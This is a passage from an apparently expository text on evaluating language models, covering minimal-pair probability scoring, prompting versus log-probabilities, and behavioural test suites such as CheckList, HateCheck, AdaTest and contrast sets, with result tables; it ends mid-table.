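The second prediction is that the difference in human ratings within a pair should follow the difference in log-probability. People had rated the sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale, and the prediction held in both English and Chinese. The correlation should again weaken as the meanings diverge, but Hu and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in Chinese. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they matched, or that the model measuring similarity was worse in Chinese. There were also only 213 Chinese pairs before filtering, so the test may have been too small to detect the effect.

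Finally, they predicted that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 with any of five scoring formulas. The equivalent figure was about 80% when each grammatical sentence was compared only with its own partner.

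No cut-off on raw probability can completely separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a million strings can each have a probability above one in a million. A language has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones. Whatever probability a model gives to an ungrammatical sentence such as "The moon emerge", infinitely many grammatical sentences must have a lower one.

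Hu and colleagues find it odd that models write almost entirely grammatical text yet assign such overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their own theory allows both. With *e* = 0.01, only about one in a hundred sentences the model generates would contain an error, but an ungrammatical sentence expressing a very common message could still be more probable than a correct sentence about something rare.

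The theory explains less about the 20% of pairs that models get wrong. Some may have mismatched messages, and others may reflect grammar that the model has not learned. Anyone defending a model could blame mismatched messages for every failure, so this explanation needs independent evidence in each case. The explanation is convincing for some older material. One published pair compares a long sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues think that loosely matched sentences in studies such as the one by Vázquez Martínez's group could make models look worse at grammar than they are.

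### Correcting for length and frequency

The five formulas differ in what they are meant to remove from the log-probability. The last column below shows the result of each for "The moon emerges", using the probabilities invented earlier (0.05, 0.001 and 0.002). The calculations also assume that the three tokens make up 5 in 100, 5 in 100,000 and 5 in a million of all tokens in ordinary text, and that the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, like GPT-2's. N is the number of tokens in the sentence.

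| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | log P(s) | −16.1 |
| Per token | log P(s) / N | −5.4 |
| Against random tokens | log P(s) + N · log(vocabulary size) | 16.4 |
| Against token frequency | log P(s) − sum of log frequencies | 9.0 |
| Against token frequency, per token (SLOR) | (log P(s) − sum of log frequencies) / N | 3.0 |

The fourth score compares the probability the model gives the sentence with the probability of drawing the same tokens at random according to their overall frequency. A score of 9.0 means that the sentence is about 8,000 times as probable under the model as under the random draw. SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) divides this score by the number of tokens. In the example, the preceding words make each token, on average, 20 times as probable as its overall frequency.

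In tests by Hu and colleagues, the per-token score and SLOR were best at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't paired. Both scores correct for length, and SLOR also corrects for rare words. These corrections helped a little, but the sentences' messages still varied too much for either score to separate them well.

Within a pair, dividing by length changes nothing if both sentences have the same number of tokens. They often don't, even when the number of words is equal. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 1,444 Ukrainian pairs both ways and also asked the models directly which sentence was correct. These are the average accuracies (%) of 19 open-weight models:

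| Phenomenon | Raw | Per token | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 95.1 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adjective agreement | 86.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 |
| Numeral and noun | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.6 |
| Case required by the verb | 76.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 77.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Form of a name used to address someone | 15.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

Dividing by length lowered accuracy in every row except the last, so it is not a safe default. One likely reason is that the later fragments of a word are easy to predict from the first. A wrong form that splits into more fragments can then get a better average.

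The last row tests the special form that standard Ukrainian requires when addressing someone by name, so that "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models usually gave the plain "Oleh" the higher probability. The special forms are about half a token longer on average, which explains some of the failure, but accuracy stayed well below chance after correcting for length. Lapa 12B, a model with extra training on Ukrainian text, reached 95% on these pairs with the per-token score but only 56% with the raw one, so whether it appears to have learned the form depends on the score used.

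Scores may also fall below chance because sentence probability reflects the language people write, which can differ from the official standard. The theory of messages and errors assumes that errors are rare in the text a model learns from. If most writers use a form that grammar books reject, *e* is large for that contrast and the ratio inverts, making the rejected form more probable. Babarytskyi and colleagues saw this with fixed expressions. The ones that models got wrong were mostly those where speakers commonly use the non-standard version. Extra Ukrainian training did little to correct the models' preference for a non-standard phrase for "raise a question" that is normal in journalism.

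### Whether knowledge of grammar should need a pair

The dispute over paired comparisons began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023). Instead of using probabilities, the study asked three models, all now obsolete, whether sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong, changed their answers when asked again and tended to say yes. A group including Hu then compared probabilities within minimal pairs based on the same material and concluded that models agree well with people.

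Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that comparing the probabilities of two sentences holds models to a different standard from people, who can judge a single sentence without seeing a better version of it. They argued that if a model's probabilities contain knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

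Hu and colleagues answer that their theory predicts the lack of a cut-off, even for a model with excellent grammar. A language model estimates how probable text is, which depends on content as well as form. They add that a fair test has to suit what it is testing, and they compare an unsuitable one to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a general version of this mistake, in which a tester overlooks a task's side demands, which can make a competent model fail.

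Leivada's group has since run a new experiment. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways:

- a less common but normal phrase ("cold beer")
- the wrong word order ("water cold")
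- something odd but possible ("cold tears")
- something that makes no sense ("cold laptops")

Low probability is not a specific sign of bad grammar. In all eight open models, the nonsensical endings were less probable than the ungrammatical ones, such as "water cold". The odd endings did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and were less probable in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare inferring bad grammar from low probability to concluding that food is too salty because a diner looks disgusted, when the cook may have used too much oregano.

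Leivada and colleagues are right that nobody can infer bad grammar from low probability alone. But the theory also predicts a low probability for a sentence about craving a glass of cold laptops, since hardly anyone has reason to write one. "Cold water" and "water cold" express the same message, and the models gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The experiment is therefore evidence against using probability as a general detector of bad grammar, but not against comparing probabilities within a matched pair. It also covered only one kind of grammatical error, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that "water cold" follows the normal order in Spanish and that their models had learned from several languages.

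In a minimal-pair test, the tester supplies much of the knowledge. The tester decides that two sentences differ only in grammar, and the model's probabilities show whether it responds to that difference, but not whether it could identify the difference as grammatical. People can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, and a good score on minimal pairs does not establish that a model can do the same.

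### Asking the model instead

Asking for a judgment would test that ability more directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models of the GPT-3 era. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question. The two results would match if the model understood the question and could report its own predictions.

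The two methods often gave different results. Reading the probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. When asked, the models were also better at choosing between two sentences than at judging one alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the grammar. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a similar case about comprehension. It re-examines a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do, and finds near-perfect accuracy in the log-probabilities of Llama-2 70B.

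Hu and Levy suggest treating sentence probabilities as a model's competence, meaning its underlying knowledge, and its answers as performance, which can fall short of that knowledge. This fits larger models poorly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion were more accurate by probability than when asked, and the reverse was true of models with 70 billion or more. On Hu and Levy's account, the large models' performance would have exceeded their competence. White and Arase also found that Gemma 4 31B did far better when asked.

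Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences and asking it about their grammar seem to measure different things. In the study by Song and colleagues, both methods were quite accurate, but they often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. The study also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular. If so, they should match those probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The answers contain information about grammar, but they don't appear to be reports of the model's own sentence probabilities.

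Answers can also depend on the order of the options. Babarytskyi and colleagues labelled the two sentences A and B, asked which was standard Ukrainian, then swapped them and asked again. Ten of the 19 models nearly always chose the same letter both times, so they chose the same sentence on fewer than 5% of the pairs. Only four models chose the same sentence on more than 60% of pairs, and all four had further training to follow instructions. For three of these, accuracy did not differ significantly between comparing probabilities and asking. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, was somewhat more accurate when judged by probability. None of the 19 models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading systems.

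Averaging a model's scores over both orders of a sentence pair cancels a constant preference for one answer letter. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 5 units of log-probability and the correct sentence by 1. The correct sentence leads by 6 when it is labelled A and trails by 4 when it is labelled B. The model picks A both times, but the average of 6 and −4 is 1, which still favours the correct sentence. A model with only a letter preference would score about 50%. The basic version of Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% while choosing the same sentence both times on only 19% of pairs, so its probabilities must have contained information about the grammar. A tester who saw only its written answers would have missed most of that information. Babarytskyi and colleagues say that a score from an inconsistent model measures its preference for a position and not its grammar, which is too strong for the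 way they calculated the score.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Testers of commercial models often can't get log-probabilities. OpenAI, for example, doesn't provide them for some models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Where an interface still lists the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens, testers can use them to compare "The keys to the cabinet is" with "The keys to the cabinet are", as long as both verbs are on the list.

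A tester who sees only a model's text output can estimate a probability by sampling. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, the model continues the same opening *n* times, and the estimate is the number of times a given word comes next, divided by *n*. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model whose true probabilities are available for comparison. The correlation between estimated and true probabilities was 0.71 with one sample per position, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. These figures come from a very large body of text, and the paper's method needed only a roughly correct ranking.

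A single minimal pair is much harder to estimate by sampling, because the ungrammatical word is usually rare. In the invented moon example, "emerges" has a probability of 0.002 after "The moon" and "emerge" has 0.0001. A thousand samples would contain "emerges" about twice and would probably not contain "emerge" at all. Seeing "emerge" ten times would take about 100,000 samples. The words before the difference are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel out, but the probabilities of any words after it have to be estimated separately for each sentence.

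*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) faces the same problem when it adds up word-by-word estimates for a whole text. It smooths the estimates and adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a word has no matches. This can be good enough for comparing long passages, but the result for a minimal pair could depend more on these corrections than on the model. Sampling also requires a system that continues the tester's text, and a chat product may reply to it instead.

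For most closed models, the practical choice is to ask the model which sentence is better, several times and in both orders, and to report how often the answer changes. This measures how well the model judges grammar when asked. Song and colleagues found that such judgments agree only weakly with the model's probabilities, so they are a poor substitute when the probabilities are unavailable.

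## Capability checklists and their three types of test

Minimal pairs mostly test a model's knowledge of a language. A company that uses a model to sort customer reviews has the narrower concern of whether the model still labels a review correctly when it contains a negation, a typing error or an unfamiliar place name. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList in 2020 for problems like this. It combines a method for deciding what to test with free software that generates the test cases.

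### The matrix

The tester draws up a matrix with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. Testers should add any others their task needs. Some cells stay empty because not every type of test suits every capability.

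| Type of test | What the tester supplies | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | Simple examples with their correct labels | The model gives a label that the tester does not accept |
| Invariance test | Inputs, and a change that should not affect the output | The predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional test | Inputs, and a change that should move the output in a known direction | The output moves the wrong way (for sentiment scores, by more than 0.1) |

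Only the minimum functionality test always needs correct labels. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests, so a tester can run them on real text that nobody has labelled. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets addressed to airlines. In one invariance test they swapped place names, for example "Cuba" for "Canada", which should not affect the sentiment. In one directional test they added an insult such as "You are lame." Some directional tests specify the new answer. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one, a model that detects duplicate questions should now classify them as different.

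The 0.1 threshold keeps trivial changes from counting as failures. Suppose a model labels a tweet positive whenever the probability of "positive" is above 0.5. If swapping the place name moves that probability from 0.52 to 0.47, the label flips but the model passes, because the change is only 0.05. A move from 0.60 to 0.40 fails. A move from 0.95 to 0.60 passes because the label stays the same, so a model can pass an invariance test even when its scores shift a lot. The directional test with insults is also lenient, because the score must not rise by more than 0.1 but doesn't have to fall. A model whose score didn't change would pass. With a chat model, whose answers can differ from one run to the next, the tester also needs to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same.

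### One row: negation in sentiment analysis

To test negation, a tester could begin with the sentence "I didn't love the food" and turn it into a template:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Each slot in the template has a word list. With "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing, the software makes all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and longer lists give hundreds. Every sentence from this template should get the label "negative", so the tester labels the template once instead of labelling each sentence.

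The software also helps the tester find words for the lists. The tester blanks out a word, as in "I really ___ the flight", and RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, returns "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester has to sort these by hand, because putting "regret" in the list of positive verbs would produce test sentences with the wrong expected label.

The failure rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) defines it as 100 minus the model's accuracy. A model that mislabels 3 of the 12 sentences has a failure rate of 25%. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases from this template.

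Ribeiro and colleagues leave the other two cells of the negation row empty in their illustration, but a tester could fill them. An invariance test could change "I didn't love the food" to "I did not love the food", which should leave the label unchanged. A directional test could change "I love the food" to "I didn't love the food", which should lower the positive score. It would make sense to be stricter here than with the insults and count any result except a fall in that score as a failure.

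### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The results are now history, but they explain why the method attracted attention. These are the failure rates (%) on four kinds of negation:

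| Example | Accepted label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private. | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

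Microsoft's service handled most of the short sentences but almost none in which the negation came at the end or other words separated it from the praise.

In the usual benchmark, BERT and RoBERTa correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation. A real review often has other clues to its sentiment, so a model can label it correctly without using the negation. The template sentences have no such clues. The evidence that the benchmark hid a weakness is convincing for BERT, which failed most of the cases in three of the four rows, but less so for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's worst result is on neutral sentences, and its training data had only positive and negative labels. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Otherwise, RoBERTa had serious trouble only when other words came between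 the negation and the praise.

The same method exposed failures in other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa had scored higher than people on a benchmark for detecting duplicate questions. When two questions differed only in "before" and "after", BERT wrongly called them duplicates 98% of the time and RoBERTa 34.4%. A second test of the same distinction used questions about someone's life before or after "becoming" something, and BERT failed every case while RoBERTa failed none. "Understanding the order of events" is therefore a convenient heading for a group of tests on which a single model's results can vary widely.

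The words used to fill a template's slots also affect the results. A larger BERT, fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, was given texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when he was not the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when she was not. The bias reversed when "secretary" replaced "doctor". Averaging over all the names and jobs would have shown a problem with negation but hidden how heavily the model's errors depended on gender.

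### Whether the method helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had in-house benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customer complaints. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and asked to keep using the tool. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these bugs the team would have found in five hours of ordinary testing.

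The second study did have one. Eighteen people with experience in language processing, six in each group, had two hours to find faults in the BERT model for duplicate questions. One group got no guidance, one got the list of capabilities, and one got the list and the template software. They wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives the average per person:

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
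|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the additional bugs were found because of the list. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40, but people found only slightly more bugs, and with six people per group the difference could be due to chance. Participants without the list tested almost nothing beyond vocabulary, synonyms and typing errors. Participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, although a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical results.

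### HateCheck

If a checklist's usefulness depends mostly on which capabilities it lists, it matters how they were chosen. Researchers wrote CheckList's ten capabilities to suit almost any task. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* for one task, detecting hate speech in English, and took more care over what to include. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hateful remarks to condemn them, so the suite tests such "counter speech".

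HateCheck tests 29 "functionalities", chosen from 59 candidates, which are narrower than CheckList's capabilities. Eighteen cover hateful posts and 11 cover harmless posts that resemble them. Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and if fewer than four agreed with the intended label of any case made from a template, the researchers removed the whole template.

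The harmless cases turned out to be essential for interpreting the results. The table gives the accuracy (%) of two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, around the end of 2020:

| Cases | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Negated hate, e.g. "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
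| Counter speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Not hateful | 48.2 | 86.6 |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything harmless, including most threats, so its high score in the second row isn't evidence that it handled negation well. Perspective had the opposite problem and seems to have reacted to hateful words regardless of how the rest of the sentence used them. If every case in a test has the same label, a model can pass by always giving that label, so the test needs to be paired with one whose cases have the opposite label. CheckList's "I didn't love the food" also needs such a pair, because a model that labelled every review negative would pass it.

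Templates have the advantage of putting each group's name into identical sentences, so any difference in accuracy between groups must come from the name. One of two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and roughly 70% of those about each of the other six groups.

### Results for recent models

Researchers have since extended HateCheck to many more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, with 27 tests for most of them. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested 12 more recent models. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a model misses hateful posts or wrongly flags others. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model since superseded, did best, scoring from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Gemini scored between 76.5 and 84.6, and DeepSeek between 66.0 and 77.3,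 which was worse than some much smaller open models.

The weak points are much the same as in 2020. Most models recognised direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They generally did worst on counter speech and also did poorly on negated hate. Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned the nine open models on labelled social media posts. Accuracy on counter speech improved in several languages, but for many models it stayed below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers suspect that the posts contained plenty of open abuse but too few examples of people objecting to it.

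Recent tests show that the wording of a negation still affects models' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests models on statements that express the same negation with a prefix or with the word "not", a difference like that between "improbable" and "not probable". Accuracy differed dramatically between the two. The same paper cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models judged whether actions were acceptable. The models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one. These tests are harder than CheckList's, so they don't show whether today's models would still fail on "The food is not poor".

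The right answer to a test item is not always obvious. *Not What You Meant* (2026) uses problems whose answer depends on which formal definition of negation applies. When the prompt didn't specify a definition, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol defaulted to the same reading. When it did, the results of the leading commercial models diverged from those of smaller open models. A tester who wants a particular reading therefore needs to state it, or the test may count a reasonable answer as a failure. CheckList handles a simpler version of this problem by accepting either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor".

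### Language models as test writers

Writing tests by hand is slow, and people tend to think of the same few sentences. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) addresses this with AdaTest, a tool in which the tester starts with a few examples on one topic and GPT-3 writes many similar ones. The software runs them on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first. The tester checks the first few and keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

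Repeating this moves the suggestions towards failures. One tester began with "This is not good", and Microsoft's sentiment service put the probability that it was positive at 0%. The probability was 28% for a later suggestion, "I didn't think the pizza was any good". After two more rounds, the tester reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", and the probability was 94%.

Ten experts tried both tools, with eight minutes for each task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Some of these failures were on topics where CheckList had found hardly any. The Microsoft service had passed all of CheckList's cases on one test of negated praise, but AdaTest users found that it labelled "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive. A 0% failure rate on a template applies only to the wordings that the template can produce.

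AdaTest and templates are better at finding faults than at estimating how common they are. AdaTest searches for failures, so the number it finds is a poor measure of how often the model would fail in normal use. A failure rate from a template doesn't measure that either, because nobody chose the sentences to match how often people write them.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, use a language model earlier in the process, to discover what to test. Llama 2 7B wrote 100,000 sentences and judged their sentiment, and so did the model under test. People then searched the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreements for patterns and turned what they found into templates. Three of the templates show how much depends on wording. The figures are the accuracy (%) of two small sentiment models when the correct label is "positive":

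| Example | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| This book is not awful. | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| I don't think this book is awful. | 46.9 | 70.5 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. | 0.0 | 76.9 |

A tester with only the first template would have reported that both models handle negation almost perfectly. However, the search also misses mistakes that Llama 2 and the model under test share, because the people looking for patterns only see sentences on which the two models disagree.

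### Template sentences and real posts

Template sentences are short, tidy and repetitive, and those in HateCheck average under nine words. Templates also fail to capture how real abuse differs from group to group, as Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) point out in *GPT-HateCheck*. A template such as "All [group] are stupid" can't represent the accusations of crime that people make against immigrants in particular, so a model might pass the template and still miss those accusations.

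GPT-3.5 wrote posts for 24 of HateCheck's functionalities, and a second model checked whether each post fitted its test. For negated hate, the second model first had to find a negation in the post. A program then deleted the negating words, and the post was kept only if the remaining text was judged hateful. Across all the tests, 4,731 of 5,874 posts were kept.

The filter let some errors through. One published case calls for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated", but it is labelled "not hateful" because it is supposed to show abuse of a group without protected status. HateCheck's definition of hate speech includes sexual orientation as a protected characteristic, so a model that correctly called this case hateful would be marked wrong.

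Ng and colleagues made test cases both from templates and with a language model. Native speakers checked 16,415 of the template cases, and 83% met every criterion. Of 400 model-written cases, 72% did, although their criteria also included matching the intended group and test. The most common fault in the model-written cases was failing to match the intended test, for which average scores ranged from 0.47 (Indonesian) to 0.70 (Thai) on a scale from 0 to 1. A mismatched case may still be a realistic post with a correct label, but a failure on it doesn't point to the capability it is listed under, so it doesn't serve the main purpose of a checklist.

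The models generally scored lower on the machine-written cases. For example, o3's score fell from 89.0 to 81.5 in Indonesian and from 87.6 to 84.9 in Vietnamese. Ng and colleagues take this as a sign that colloquial language exposes weaknesses that templates hide. That is plausible, but incorrect labels would also lower the scores, and people checked only 400 of the 19,802 machine-written cases.

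Newer models can help check test items, though negation remains difficult. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna's checks with those of human judges on the same items. The model and the judges agreed on 96.7% of decisions about grammar but only 84.6% of decisions about whether the negation applied to the intended part of the sentence, which is what the test depends on.

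### Who chooses the capabilities, and what they miss

Testers can easily spot an empty cell in the matrix, but not a capability that was never given a row. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a software team that had already used CheckList to test a model that picked out tasks from emails and meeting notes. The team had checked that swapping one person's name for another made no difference, but had never tried a pronoun. Using AdaTest, the team discovered that the model could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

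The choice of who writes the tests also affects which failures are found. In another of Ribeiro and Lundberg's experiments, 24 Americans without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that Perspective classified as toxic. Each wrote statements for their own side and for the other side, in random order. Six other people then judged whether the statements written for their own side were ones they might appropriately post. They approved twice as many when the writer belonged to that side. Evidently, people are worse at writing such statements for a group they don't belong to.

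For SEAHateCheck, local experts used national legislation as a guide to which groups to include. As a result, the suite has tests about age for Thailand and Vietnam but not for Indonesia, and tests about vulnerable workers only for Thailand. A moderation system that passed the Indonesian tests could still fail to detect abuse of old people. The suite also largely leaves out posts that mix two languages, although these are common in the region.

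HateCheck is biased towards cases with clear labels. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and anything that depends on the rest of a conversation. These exclusions make the results easier to trust, but human moderators probably find the excluded cases the hardest. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, a later version of AdaTest that does let testers mark a case "Not sure".

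The number of cases is a poor measure of coverage. HateCheck's 460 original templates produced 3,495 sentences, and seven times as many group names would have produced thousands more without testing any new kind of sentence. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring variety instead. One suggestion is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and check that the tests are spread across the resulting space. This would reveal repetitive tests, but two sentences that differ only in "not" may lie close together in that space, even though a test of negation needs both.

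Coverage is easier to define when a system has written rules. *AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for conversational agents in airline, retail, telecom and banking settings, and counts how many explicit boundaries the tests cover and on which sides. If an airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, a full set of tests would include one request just before the deadline and one just after. Negation and sarcasm have no written rules of this kind, so the capabilities listed for them still depend on what the testers and the people they consult can think of.

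## Contrast sets made by editing test examples

Contrast sets are made by editing existing test examples, so they stay closer to real text than template sentences do. Gardner and colleagues count a model as passing a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

One example comes from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. The passage describes the American athlete Deion Sanders, who played in baseball's World Series in 1992. The original question is whether he ever won a World Series, and the answer is no. Changing "win" to "play in" makes the answer yes. A model that only matched names in the question to names in the passage would probably answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

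### Local decision boundaries and consistency

Gardner and colleagues define the method in terms of a decision boundary, which divides all possible inputs according to their correct answers. Call the original example *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *x′*) be its distance from another input *x′*, whose correct answer is *y′*. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all inputs within some small distance ε, together with their correct answers:

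{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample from this set, usually chosen so that *y′* differs from the correct answer to *x*. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance between two texts, so the expert decides what counts as a small edit. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets the original and all the edits right:

consistency = contrast sets with every answer right / all contrast sets

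An adversarial example is nearly the reverse of such an edit, because it changes the model's answer while the right answer stays the same. Researchers usually find one by trying edits on a particular model until something works. For example, a misspelling might turn a model's verdict on a hotel review from positive to negative. Contrast sets reveal the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its answer after an edit that changes the right one.

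Editing also has an advantage over writing sentences from scratch, because an edited example keeps most of the original wording, and with it any shortcut that worked on the original. In DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, many questions ask which of two events happened first. Paragraphs usually describe events in the order they happened, so a model can often answer correctly by picking the event mentioned first. The experts rearranged the events in the passage or swapped their dates. A model can still apply the shortcut to the edited version, but the shortcut now gives the wrong answer.

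### The ten-dataset study

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best of its time. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores (%) are history:

| Dataset | Task | Edits per set | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
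| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events in news articles | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| English treebanks | Attaching phrases in a sentence | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is a remark for or against a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Reading with pronouns to resolve | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
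| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new case | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Typical times and durations | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model did worse on the edited examples. The largest fall was from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Consistency was lower still, but it can't be compared across datasets, partly because a model has to get nearly six answers right on average to pass a BoolQ set and only two to pass an IMDb set.

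Gardner and colleagues concluded that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the original data. A lower score on the edited examples doesn't establish this by itself, because those examples could be harder or some could be mislabelled, in which case people would do worse on them too. To check, the researchers tested themselves on four datasets, using at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each. Nobody answered examples they had written.

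| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
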